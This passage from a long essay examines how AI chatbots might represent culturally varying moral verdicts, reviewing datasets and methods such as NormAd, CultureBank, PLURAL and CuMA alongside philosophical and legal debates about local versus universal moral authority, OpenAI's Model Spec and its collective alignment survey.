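Partial pooling does best in every row, and its advantage is largest when there are few local judges, but it can reverse a small community's majority verdict. Suppose 60% of a community's judges accept an act and the overall average is 45%. With ten local judges, the estimate is 49.4%, so the repository stores "unacceptable". With 100, it is 57.1%, so the repository stores "acceptable". Two communities with the same level of support for an act could therefore get opposite verdicts because one had fewer judges.

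Communities with unusual views lose the most accuracy under partial pooling. Group A's rate is 24.5 points above the average for all users. If Group A had ten judges of its own, partial pooling would have a typical error of about 0.17, compared with 0.145 for those ten judges alone. The formula reduces the average error across communities, but not the error for every community.

The makers also have to estimate *t*, and can do so only from communities that have already supplied many judgments. If these are mostly Western, the estimate may be too low, and the formula will then pull other communities too far towards the average. Using a single value for all cases would also be a mistake, because Barrett and colleagues found that societies differ more over some kinds of case than others.

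The same reasoning applies to an individual within a community. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) recommends that a system that knows little about a user treat knowledge about the user's community as a revisable starting point, and that this knowledge not override values the user has expressed. If the official has said that she considers favouring relatives corrupt, the average view in her country should not change the advice she gets.

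### Giving a model the local rule

Telling a model which country a question concerns might remove the need to collect local cases. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) tested this in *NormAd*, using 2,633 short stories they built about etiquette in 75 countries. They asked models whether a character's behaviour was acceptable, unacceptable or neutral (neither supported nor forbidden by the relevant custom). In one story, Sarah eats with her left hand. The model received either the country (India), the country and a general value ("hygiene in dining"), or the specific rule to avoid eating with the left hand.

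| Information given | Accuracy of the best models | Accuracy of people |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 51–56% | Not tested |
| Country and general value | 59–63% | 91.6% |
| Specific rule | 71–88% | 95.6% |

The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now several generations old, and the 91.6% figure comes from only 36 stories about India, China and South Korea. But models did much better when the prompt contained the local rule, which supports retrieving local cases instead of relying on a country's name. They also did better on stories from English-speaking countries than on those from African and Islamic countries, so a country's name may help least where developers have collected the fewest cases.

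Even with the specific rule, the best models recognised neutral stories as neutral only 42% of the time, while people did so 98% of the time. A model using a local repository could make the same kind of mistake by applying a local precedent that has no bearing on the question. For example, it might respond to the official's question about overtime pay by discussing loyalty to relatives.

GPT-4 wrote the stories from the Cultural Atlas, a reference work that Australian organisations created to teach the Australian public about other cultures. Its compilers interviewed members of the communities and had experts check the entries. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that it records only the dominant account of each country's customs. The Atlas therefore describes local rules, but organisations in another country chose which rules to include and how to describe them.

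*CultureBank* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected cultural knowledge from English comments on TikTok and Reddit. A program sorted through the comments, grouped those that described the same custom, and summarised each group as an entry. This produced 11,754 entries from TikTok and 11,236 from Reddit. Each entry names a cultural group and gives an agreement level, the share of the grouped comments that support the description.

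The agreement level records some of the disagreement that a single label leaves out, but a group can contain as few as five comments. If three of five agree, the entry shows 60%, which is very weak evidence about a whole society. The TikTok comments also came from posts tagged "culture shock" or "cultural difference", so an entry may describe how visitors saw a custom rather than how the people who practise it judge it.

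Many CultureBank entries are not verdicts, such as one describing Americans in France who are surprised by electricity bills. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), which uses CultureBank to test automatically generated norms, excludes entries that contain no applicable norm. A repository's makers would also have to exclude such entries, then collect verdicts on the rest.

Training on CultureBank produced small gains. The average similarity between the open model Mixtral's answers and national survey results rose from 79.5 to 81.8 out of 100. On a test of inferences that Americans and Indians had labelled separately, Mixtral's score rose from 59.9 to 61.5 for the American labels and from 60.8 to 61.3 for the Indian ones. But a version that Shi and colleagues trained with preferences between answers scored lower than the original model on this test, at 56.3 and 55.4.

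### Separate models for separate communities

Another approach stores each community's views in a model of its own. In *Modular Pluralism* (2024), researchers at the University of Washington and New York University trained six small language models on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. When a question arrives, each small model writes a comment, and a larger model uses the comments in one of three ways:

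- It summarises all of them to show the range of reasonable views.
- It selects the comment that best fits an attribute the user has named, and answers from that.
- It estimates the probability of each answer separately from each comment, then averages the estimates according to each community's share of the population.

Averaging by population produces the kind of result a shared repository would store, while selecting one comment resembles using a local repository. The summary is closer to the fallback a layered system could use when it has no suitable local case. If the official's community had never judged a case about nephews, the system would give her several views and the reasons for them.

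The researchers compared the models' answers with opinion surveys from several countries. Their method reduced the distance between the two by 14.9% on average, but by 25.8% for the United States and only 9.3% for Nigeria. In one configuration of Llama 2, the distance for Nigeria rose from 0.274 to 0.296. The researchers link the uneven gains to the six small models' training material, which came mostly from American news and forums.

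They then trained further models on CultureBank, one per continent. Adding the Asian model to the original six reduced the distance from survey answers in Japan and India by an average of 5.2%, and adding the African one reduced it for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7%. Results for other countries stayed about the same. This is an advantage over retraining a single model, where new data from one society can change the answers everyone gets.

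Replacing the original six models with the continental ones made the match with worldwide surveys slightly worse, and only a mixture of both sets improved it. On a survey of Americans, both the continental models and the mixture did considerably worse than the original six. A "model of Asia" also represents an odd community, since it groups Japan with India and Saudi Arabia.

A developer can add a small model for an underrepresented community, but its comments may not affect the larger model's answer. On average, the larger model's summary reflected only 51.2% of the small models' comments, and about a third of the summary's sentences came from none of them.

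In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained a separate version of a model for each of 20 countries. They chose 100 respondents per country from the Integrated Values Survey, which has national samples from 92 countries, to match each population by sex, age and education. They kept 41 groups of questions about what people ought to do or value, and dropped 18 about habits or beliefs about the world. Language models then turned each respondent's answers into everyday questions with two replies, one that fitted the respondent's values and one that did not. This produced about 500,000 examples.

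The verdicts in PLURAL therefore come from local people's values, but the situations and wording come from three models, built by American, French and Chinese companies, which wrote all the examples in English. The 500,000 examples are based on the values of only 2,000 people, or about 250 per person. For any one question, a country's estimate has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points. In the partial-pooling illustration, 100 judges would get a weight of 0.81, so even these national samples would benefit from some outside information.

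Agarwal and colleagues found that converting survey answers into generated examples kept most of the differences between countries but blurred some of them. A program could identify which of five countries a respondent came from 89.4% of the time using the original answers and 78.0% of the time using the generated examples, compared with 20% by guessing.

The researchers then trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on PLURAL for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe and gave them 900 dilemmas from the LLM-GLOBE benchmark. Another model scored the answers on nine cultural dimensions, and the researchers compared these scores with a survey of middle managers. Training on PLURAL reduced the average error by up to 27.7% compared with strong alternatives. Middle managers are a narrow standard for a whole country, but their answers came from a different survey from the training data, so the models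 could not succeed just by memorising the training answers.

People in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the PLURAL versions' answers more typical of their country's values than the comparison models' answers. The 176 evaluators saw answers to the dilemmas on which the models' automated scores differed most, so the test shows that people can notice large differences but doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would notice any. Evaluators also didn't rate whether they agreed with the answers. There was no such test in Malaysia or Zimbabwe because the recruitment platform had too few participants there. Local repositories would face the same obstacle, since the communities that most need their own judges are often the hardest to recruit from.

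Separate versions for every country become expensive to maintain, and country is only one of the things that shape a user's views. *CuMA* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps one model and adds eight small sets of weights, called adapters. A component called a router reads the question together with a description of the user, such as "a 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand", and activates two of the eight adapters. Users with similar profiles tend to activate the same adapters, so the system can make a guess even about a group missing from its training data.

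In a test, the version of CuMA built on Llama 3.1 8B correctly predicted 50.5% of people's answers to the World Values Survey. Retraining all of the same model's weights on the same data, without adapters, gave 45.3%. CuMA's gain is modest. Two people with identical profiles often give different answers, which limits how accurately any model can predict answers from a profile.

Sun and colleagues attribute the gain to "mean collapse", in which one set of weights trained on conflicting values settles on a bland average that suits nobody. Their proof uses a simplified model that can represent only one cluster of answers, whereas a language model can give 70% probability to one answer and 30% to another. The proof also assumes that differences between groups are far larger than differences within them. This assumption fails for groups A and B, where the squared difference between the groups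 is only about 0.56 times the variance within them, yet the groups still need opposite verdicts. A layered repository can therefore be worthwhile even where cultures overlap heavily, as they did in most of the studies of human judges.

None of these experiments compares the three designs on the same set of moral cases. They show that models can use local information, but most measure agreement with surveys of general values. A model that matches Brazil's average attitude to family could still wrongly predict what Brazilians would say about the official and her nephew.

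### Choosing the user's community

The experiments also supplied the relevant country or profile in advance, so their results do not include the mistakes a chatbot would make when working out who its user is.

Language is the easiest clue to a user's culture, and Lee and colleagues use it as a stand-in for culture, counting all the regions where people speak it. A local repository chosen by language would give Spanish speakers in Madrid and Oaxaca the same verdicts. A bilingual user might get different advice about her nephew depending on which language she typed in. Many people also write to chatbots in English because they expect better answers, and they would get English speakers' verdicts without having asked for them.

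Location distinguishes users in Madrid from users in Oaxaca, but it can misclassify migrants. If the Filipino nurse working in Qatar asks how much of her wages to send to her brothers, expectations in the Philippines probably matter most. If she asks whether she may accept a gift from a patient, the customs and rules of her hospital in Qatar matter more. No single label for her suits both questions. NormAd attaches a country to the situation, while CuMA attaches a profile to the user, and a repository may need both.

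Developers can also let users choose the moral framework for an answer, as in the earlier systems that *CommunityBench* (2026) describes. Rao and colleagues favour letting users specify their own values or refuse cultural adaptation altogether, and they warn that people may find excessive imitation of their culture manipulative. But many users will never open the settings, and those who do can choose only from the communities that a developer has listed. The official could also pick whichever community is most tolerant of hiring relatives. A fixed layer would limit this kind of choice, at least in the cases it covers.

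A system that guesses from names, dialect or topics spares the user this choice, but its guesses are unreliable for small groups. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of a country's users belong to a minority, and the system correctly recognises 90% of them but also mistakes 10% of other users for members. Out of 1,000 users, it labels 45 members and 95 non-members as the minority, so only 32% of the people with the label belong to the group. The same problem arises whenever a group is small compared with the system's rate of false alarms. The system may also have to infer a user's religion or ethnicity, which the user might not want.

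Even a correct label can lead to stereotyping. Sun and colleagues measured one form of it by calculating how much probability would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, for predicted survey answers to match the full range of answers people gave. On a model from the Qwen3 family, CuMA scored 0.19, while systems that chose adapters from the question alone scored 0.28 (lower is better), although these systems were competitive at predicting individual answers. Sun and colleagues infer that the other systems had learned a typical answer and missed the variation around it. In the example of the two groups, such a system might be almost certain that a member of group B rejects the act, even though 35% of the group accept it.

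This result suggests that information about users can reduce stereotyping if the model learns a range of views for each group. But the measure covers only survey predictions, so it does not show whether users would feel that a chatbot had reduced them to their age and religion. Sun and colleagues also report that CuMA's predictions were less uncertain than those of ordinary models. They treat this as an improvement, but it is one only if people in the group agree with each other.

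A local repository can have the same problem within a country that a shared repository has worldwide. Suppose 90% of a country's people belong to a majority in which 35% accept an act, and 10% belong to a minority in which 70% do. The national rate is 38.5%, so the local verdict is "unacceptable", and 70% of the minority disagree with it. Whether the minority should have to accept that verdict is a moral question that the figures cannot settle. Giving the minority its own repository would remove much of the disagreement, but that repository would need its own judges. Dividing material by group can also leave little for each one. CultureBank includes groups as specific as Asian Americans and international students, but its TikTok entries cover 730 groups, an average of 16 entries for each.

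A system can avoid some of these errors without knowing the user's community, by looking up the verdicts of every community the user might plausibly belong to. If judges in the Philippines and Qatar would give the nurse the same answer about the gift, the system can give her that answer. Otherwise, it can ask her which hospital rules apply or tell her how the two groups of judges differ.

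## When a local verdict should count

If judges in the Philippines and Qatar disagree about the nurse's gift, a repository's makers cannot determine which verdict she should get by counting votes. They have to decide who has authority over the case. Caputo raises a similar question about judges and language models, since both apply general words to situations nobody foresaw and so have to rely on somebody's values. Philosophers, anthropologists and courts have argued about this authority for far longer than AI developers have, mostly with governments in mind. Unlike a law, a chatbot's advice is not binding, but one company can give the same advice in every country at once.

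### The case for local authority

Michael Walzer argues in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that a society is just if its members live by their own shared understandings of things such as public office, kinship and medical care, and that outsiders who override those understandings disrespect the people who created them. By this argument from self-determination, Indians should decide how much a grown son owes his parents, since they live in the resulting families. Susan Moller Okin replied in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989) that where some people have long dominated others, the "shared" understandings may belong to the dominant group. Walzer allows for disagreement and wants a society's institutions to give it a hearing. A repository that stores a one-word verdict for each case cannot represent that disagreement, so self-determination is a better argument for recording how local judges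 split than for recording only their majority verdict.

Local people also know what an act means. In *Thick Description* (1973), the anthropologist Clifford Geertz borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which one boy's eyelid twitches and another boy winks at a friend. A camera would record the same movement for both, but only somebody who knows the local code can tell that the wink is a message. Similarly, an outsider may mistake an envelope of cash for a bribe when it is an ordinary wedding gift.

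But people can also miss the faults in customs they know well. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Amartya Sen recalls Adam Smith's observation that even the philosophers of ancient Athens accepted the killing of unwanted infants, because long custom had made it seem normal. Sen therefore wants people to check local prejudice by considering the reasons of distant observers. Because local people know what the acts in a case mean, they have a strong claim to write it and choose its key dimensions, but a weaker claim to be its only judges.

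Another argument is that imposed norms do harm. Lila Abu-Lughod, in *Do Muslim Women Really Need Saving?* (2002), describes how American public figures used the liberation of Afghan women to justify a war. She compares them with Lord Cromer, who condemned the veil while governing Egypt for Britain but opposed votes for women at home. She asks outsiders to listen to what the women want and to consider their own countries' part in the women's situation, not to stay silent. Martha Nussbaum had already answered this kind of argument in *Women and Human Development* (2000) by pointing out that local traditions also impose norms, often on women who had no part in making them. The women who protest against a custom belong to the culture as much as its defenders do.

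### The case for shared verdicts

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her husband may hit her for going out without his permission. If the chatbot relies on a local repository and most judges in her region think he may, it will tell her so, while a woman elsewhere will hear that her husband has no such right. Nussbaum holds that every person is entitled to certain basic capabilities, including bodily safety, wherever she was born. Few defenders of local authority would disagree in this case. In *Thick and Thin* (1994), Walzer himself accepts a minimal morality that people recognise across borders. He recalls watching demonstrators in Prague in 1989 carry signs that read "Truth" and "Justice", and knowing at once what they meant. But he would not have expected them to agree with him about how to pay for health care. Equal protection therefore supports shared verdicts in only some cases.

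Shared verdicts can also protect dissenters. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997), Okin warns that outsiders who ask what a group wants tend to hear from its older men. Chandran Kukathas offers a different protection in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), allowing groups to keep their own rules only if members are free to leave. Someone who leaves a family or a religion can lose her home and income, but a user loses almost nothing by switching to another repository, so his solution suits chatbots better than villages. It works only if users know which community's verdicts they are getting.

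In *Law's Empire* (1986), Ronald Dworkin imagines a legislature that settles a dispute over abortion by forbidding it for women born in even years and allowing it for women born in odd ones. Each side gets part of what it wants, but most people would find the law unprincipled. A company might seem equally unprincipled if its chatbot told a woman in Toronto that she may refuse her brother a loan, and told the brother in Lahore that she may not. But Dworkin requires consistency of principle only within a political community, so Canada and Pakistan may have different laws. Chatbot users in different countries have no common legislature, but the same company answers them, and it would have to defend both answers if the brother and sister compared them.

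### What disagreement and agreement prove

Moral relativism is the view that a moral judgment is true or false only relative to the standards of some society or person. Different verdicts on one case do not prove relativism, because one of them may be mistaken. People may also share a principle and differ about the facts. James Rachels, in *The Elements of Moral Philosophy* (1986), imagines people who refuse to eat cows because a cow may house a dead relative's soul. They and their beef-eating neighbours agree that eating a relative is wrong, but disagree about whether a cow can house a relative's soul. A single principle can also require different acts in different places. "Do not insult your host" forbids eating with the left hand in much of India but not in Sweden.

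Disagreement can still be evidence against universal moral truths. J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics* (1977) that people probably approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the reverse. He thought this explained moral differences better than the idea that some societies perceive moral facts more clearly than others. He concluded that objective values do not exist, which is a different position from relativism. Studies of moral cases support his argument to the extent that people still disagree when they understand the story in the same way and believe the same facts. Existing studies seldom establish how much disagreement remains under those conditions.

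Even if relativism were true, it would not require deference to local verdicts. Bernard Williams pointed out in *Morality* (1972) that a popular argument starts from the claim that "right" only means right for a given society, and concludes that interfering with other societies is wrong. The conclusion uses "wrong" in a universal sense, which the claim rules out.

Agreement between countries does not settle whether a moral verdict is right. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows when a majority is a good guide. Suppose 101 people judge a question independently, and each has a 55% chance of being right. Their majority will be right about 84% of the time. If each has only a 45% chance, that figure falls to about 16%, and adding more judges lowers it further. A prejudice shared across many countries can push everyone below 50%. For centuries, people in many parts of the world accepted slavery,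 and a survey of free adults would have found broad international agreement that it was acceptable.

### Deferring to local opinion on rich and poor

The Moral Machine is a hard test for deferring to local opinion, because users in countries with greater income inequality gave more weight to a character's social status. A carmaker that did so would protect poor pedestrians least in the most unequal countries.

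Awad and colleagues do not think policy has to follow public opinion, but they give a practical reason to take it seriously. People who dislike the rules may refuse to buy self-driving cars or to tolerate them on the roads. Public acceptance is a separate matter from what is fair to the person in the road.

How much respect the preference deserves depends partly on its cause. If living with inequality taught people to value the rich more, their verdict would help justify the conditions that produced it. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), analyses how people adjust their preferences to what they can get, like the fox who decides that grapes he can't reach are sour. A poor person who ranks an executive's life above her own may have adjusted her preferences in this way. If a long-standing norm explains both the inequality and the answers, Walzer's argument has more force. The correlation is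 compatible with either explanation.

The majority everywhere favored sparing the executive over the homeless person, so a shared repository of yes-or-no verdicts would store the same verdict as the local ones. Only a rule that overrides majorities in all countries, such as the German ban on using personal features to decide whom to spare, would protect the homeless person.

Another reason to reject the preference doesn't depend on a foreign standard. When users could state their view of status directly, they most often chose equal treatment. This result is worldwide, so it may not hold in the most unequal countries. But it suggests asking people whether they endorse the preference their choices imply before treating it as their society's verdict.

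### A human-rights minimum

The repository's makers can use a list of rights, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, to separate shared cases from local ones. For each case, they check whether any possible verdict would approve of violating a right. They exclude such verdicts everywhere and let local judges choose among the rest.

*Lovelace v. Canada* (1981) is an example of the method. Canada's Indian Act took Indian status away from women who married outsiders, but not from men who did. Sandra Lovelace, a Maliseet woman, lost the right to live on her reserve and could not regain it after her marriage ended. The government told the United Nations Human Rights Committee that Indians were divided about changing the law. The Committee found that excluding her was neither reasonable nor necessary to preserve the tribe's identity. It protected her place in a local community by relying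 on a universal right, the right of members of a minority to enjoy their culture together.

The main objection is that the minimum itself reflects a particular culture. In 1947, the executive board of the American Anthropological Association warned the United Nations against a declaration that expressed only the values of Western Europe and America. When the General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights a year later, 48 states voted for it and eight abstained, but most of Africa was under colonial rule and had no vote. Makau Mutua argues in *Savages, Victims, and Saviors* (2001) that human rights campaigns still cast non-Western societies as savages and their members as victims for outsiders to rescue.

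The drafting was less Western than this history suggests. Peng Chun Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon had leading roles, and Hansa Mehta of India got "all men" changed to "all human beings". In *The Making of International Human Rights* (2016), Steven Jensen describes how newly independent states such as Jamaica and Ghana pushed for later treaties against racial and religious discrimination. In any case, the origin of a right or custom, whether Western or local, does not settle whether it is valid.

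The list's contents still depend on its sources. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights (1981) includes a duty to support one's parents if they are in need, a duty missing from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anyone who compiled the list from the Declaration alone would treat this duty as a local custom.

### Overlapping consensus

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls asked how people with incompatible religions and philosophies could support the same political principles. His answer was an *overlapping consensus*, in which each group accepts the principles for its own reasons. Freedom of religion is his standard example. A believer may support it because they think God wants faith to be free, and a follower of Kant because it respects autonomy. If a group supports religious freedom only because the group is too weak to impose its own religion, Rawls calls the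 result a *modus vivendi*, a truce that may end when the balance of power changes.

To apply this to a repository of moral cases, the makers would show a proposed verdict to people from each tradition and ask whether they could accept it on their own terms. If everyone could, the verdict would apply across all the traditions. Otherwise, local judges would decide. A high average in a survey would not be enough, because it could hide a tradition whose members all reject the verdict.

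Rawls designed the idea for citizens of one democracy. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he used a shorter list of rights for relations between peoples. He imagined a country, Kazanistan, that reserves its highest offices for Muslims but tolerates other religions and consults its minorities. He argued that liberal societies should accept it as an equal member of international society. By this standard, a repository's worldwide layer would forbid persecution but not require equal access to high office.

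It is hard to decide whose refusal should count. Rawls includes only "reasonable" doctrines, and Leif Wenar argues in *Political Liberalism: An Internal Critique* (1995) that Rawls defines the term so narrowly that it excludes many religious believers. Almost no shared verdicts may remain if the makers let every tradition veto them, but if they admit only traditions that already accept equality, they will get agreement on equality because they selected for it.

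### The margin of appreciation

The European Court of Human Rights applies one convention in 46 countries and gives each state some latitude, which it calls the *margin of appreciation*. The Court asks whether a state has interfered with a right. If so, it asks whether the interference had a basis in law, pursued a legitimate aim and was proportionate to that aim. The margin is wider where European countries disagree on a moral question, and narrower where an important part of a person's identity or private life is at stake.

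An English court convicted a publisher over *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish children's book that had a chapter on sex and sold freely in much of Europe. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the conviction by 13 votes to 1. It found no common European idea of morals and held that national authorities were better placed to judge what their society required. But in *Dudgeon v. United Kingdom* (1981), the court ruled against Northern Ireland's ban on sex between men. Although the judges accepted that many people there sincerely supported the ban, they did not think this justified such a severe intrusion into private life.

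In *Margin of Appreciation, Consensus, and Universal Standards* (1999), Eyal Benvenisti objects that the doctrine defers to national politics even where a majority restricts a minority, which cannot expect to win there. Counting countries to find a consensus makes this worse, since a group that is unpopular in most of them will find little support. The doctrine also depends on a court that hears individual complaints. If a repository's makers copied the doctrine without the court, no one would supervise local verdicts.

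### Two cases under the three rules

The table applies the rules to the son who takes a job abroad although his parents beg him to stay, and to an invented case in which a receptionist at a public clinic lets a wealthy man go ahead of a street vendor with the same illness.

| Rule | The son | The receptionist |
|---|---|---|
| Human-rights minimum | Nobody may hold him back by force; local judges decide whether he acted badly | Wrong everywhere |
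| Overlapping consensus | He must see that his parents have support; local judges decide whether their wish should keep him at home | Wrong everywhere, unless a tradition that accepts privileges of rank has a veto |
| Margin of appreciation | Wide for blaming him, narrow for taking his passport | Narrow for favouring the rich in the queue, wider for how a country pays for care |

The Universal Declaration gives everyone the right to leave any country, but it does not address whether leaving is kind. The human-rights minimum therefore settles only what others may do to the son. An overlapping consensus might go further, because the traditions that value filial duty most also allow travel. In the *Analects*, Confucius advises sons not to travel far while their parents are alive, but adds that a son who goes should have a definite destination. A liberal who thinks the choice belongs to the son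 could still agree that he should not leave dependent parents without help. This is a guess about what both sides would accept, and the makers would have to ask them.

The Universal Declaration also rules out distinctions by property or birth in people's rights, including the right to medical care, so what the receptionist did falls below the human-rights minimum. If the clinic were private and the man had paid for a faster appointment, the answer would be less clear, since many countries allow this. Under all three rules, local judges have more say in the son's case than in the receptionist's. The rules differ over whether a shared verdict could be prevented by whoever writes a list, by a tradition that refuses to accept it, or by a national authority with a good enough justification.

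### What OpenAI allows to vary by country

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, comes closest to a human-rights minimum. It gives each instruction a level of authority, from "root", which no user or developer can override, to "guideline", which a model may set aside because of context alone. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, localisation may override only guidelines, except where the law requires more. OpenAI encourages outside developers to follow the same policy but does not require it.

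In the October 2025 version, OpenAI tells its models to answer most moral questions by describing the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. If a user asks about fundamental violations of human rights, such as genocide or slavery, the model should clearly call them wrong. One of OpenAI's examples concerns the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer explains why communities value jirgas and mentions criticism that some rulings conflict with human rights. OpenAI rejects an answer that recommends replacing jirgas with modern courts. The models therefore report local opinion without treating it as authoritative. The son would probably hear several views of his duty. The answer about the receptionist is harder to predict, because the examples do not show whether favouring a rich patient is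 serious enough for the model to condemn.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that locally relevant AI should reflect "cultural norms and values". But OpenAI promises that localisation in its consumer products can change only language or tone, not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires OpenAI to remove something, the model must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. The company was testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum and teaching methods. None of the document's examples is a moral verdict that changes by country. The exception for legal compliance lets a government alter an answer by passing a law, but gives no such power to a community whose customs have no legal force.

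OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new version adds principles on following relevant social norms and lets the style of answers vary with language and culture. Objectivity remains a firmer requirement. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one by guessing what they want to hear. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a comparison of the two versions by the commentator thezvi, found the red-line principles unchanged. The limit on localisation was listed under that heading in 2025, so it presumably still applies. According to Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI concedes that its current models do not fully follow the new version.

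### Public input from 19 countries

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI also surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries about its models' behaviour. About a third of the participants lived in the United States. All had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their native language. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI chose the requests and generated the answers, so the participants supplied the verdicts and some of the relevant features, but not the situations.

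The researchers then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the 80% figure partly reflects how this model interprets the Spec.

It also reveals little about individual countries. If a third of the participants lived in the United States, the other 18 countries averaged about 37 participants each. If participants in one of those countries had agreed with the model only half the time, the overall average would have fallen by just one percentage point.

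A researcher read the participants' responses and proposed policy changes, and a reasoning model separately generated and tested its own proposals. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. They weighed safety policy and practical constraints as well as the participants' preferences, and were less likely to change rules with higher authority. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

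The project focused on preferences that participants shared, so it somewhat resembles an overlapping consensus, but it did not test whether each tradition could accept the result. OpenAI recognises that no single default will satisfy everyone where cultures are divided. It nevertheless applied the changes to one set of defaults for all countries, and it mentions separate sets for different value systems only as possible future work.
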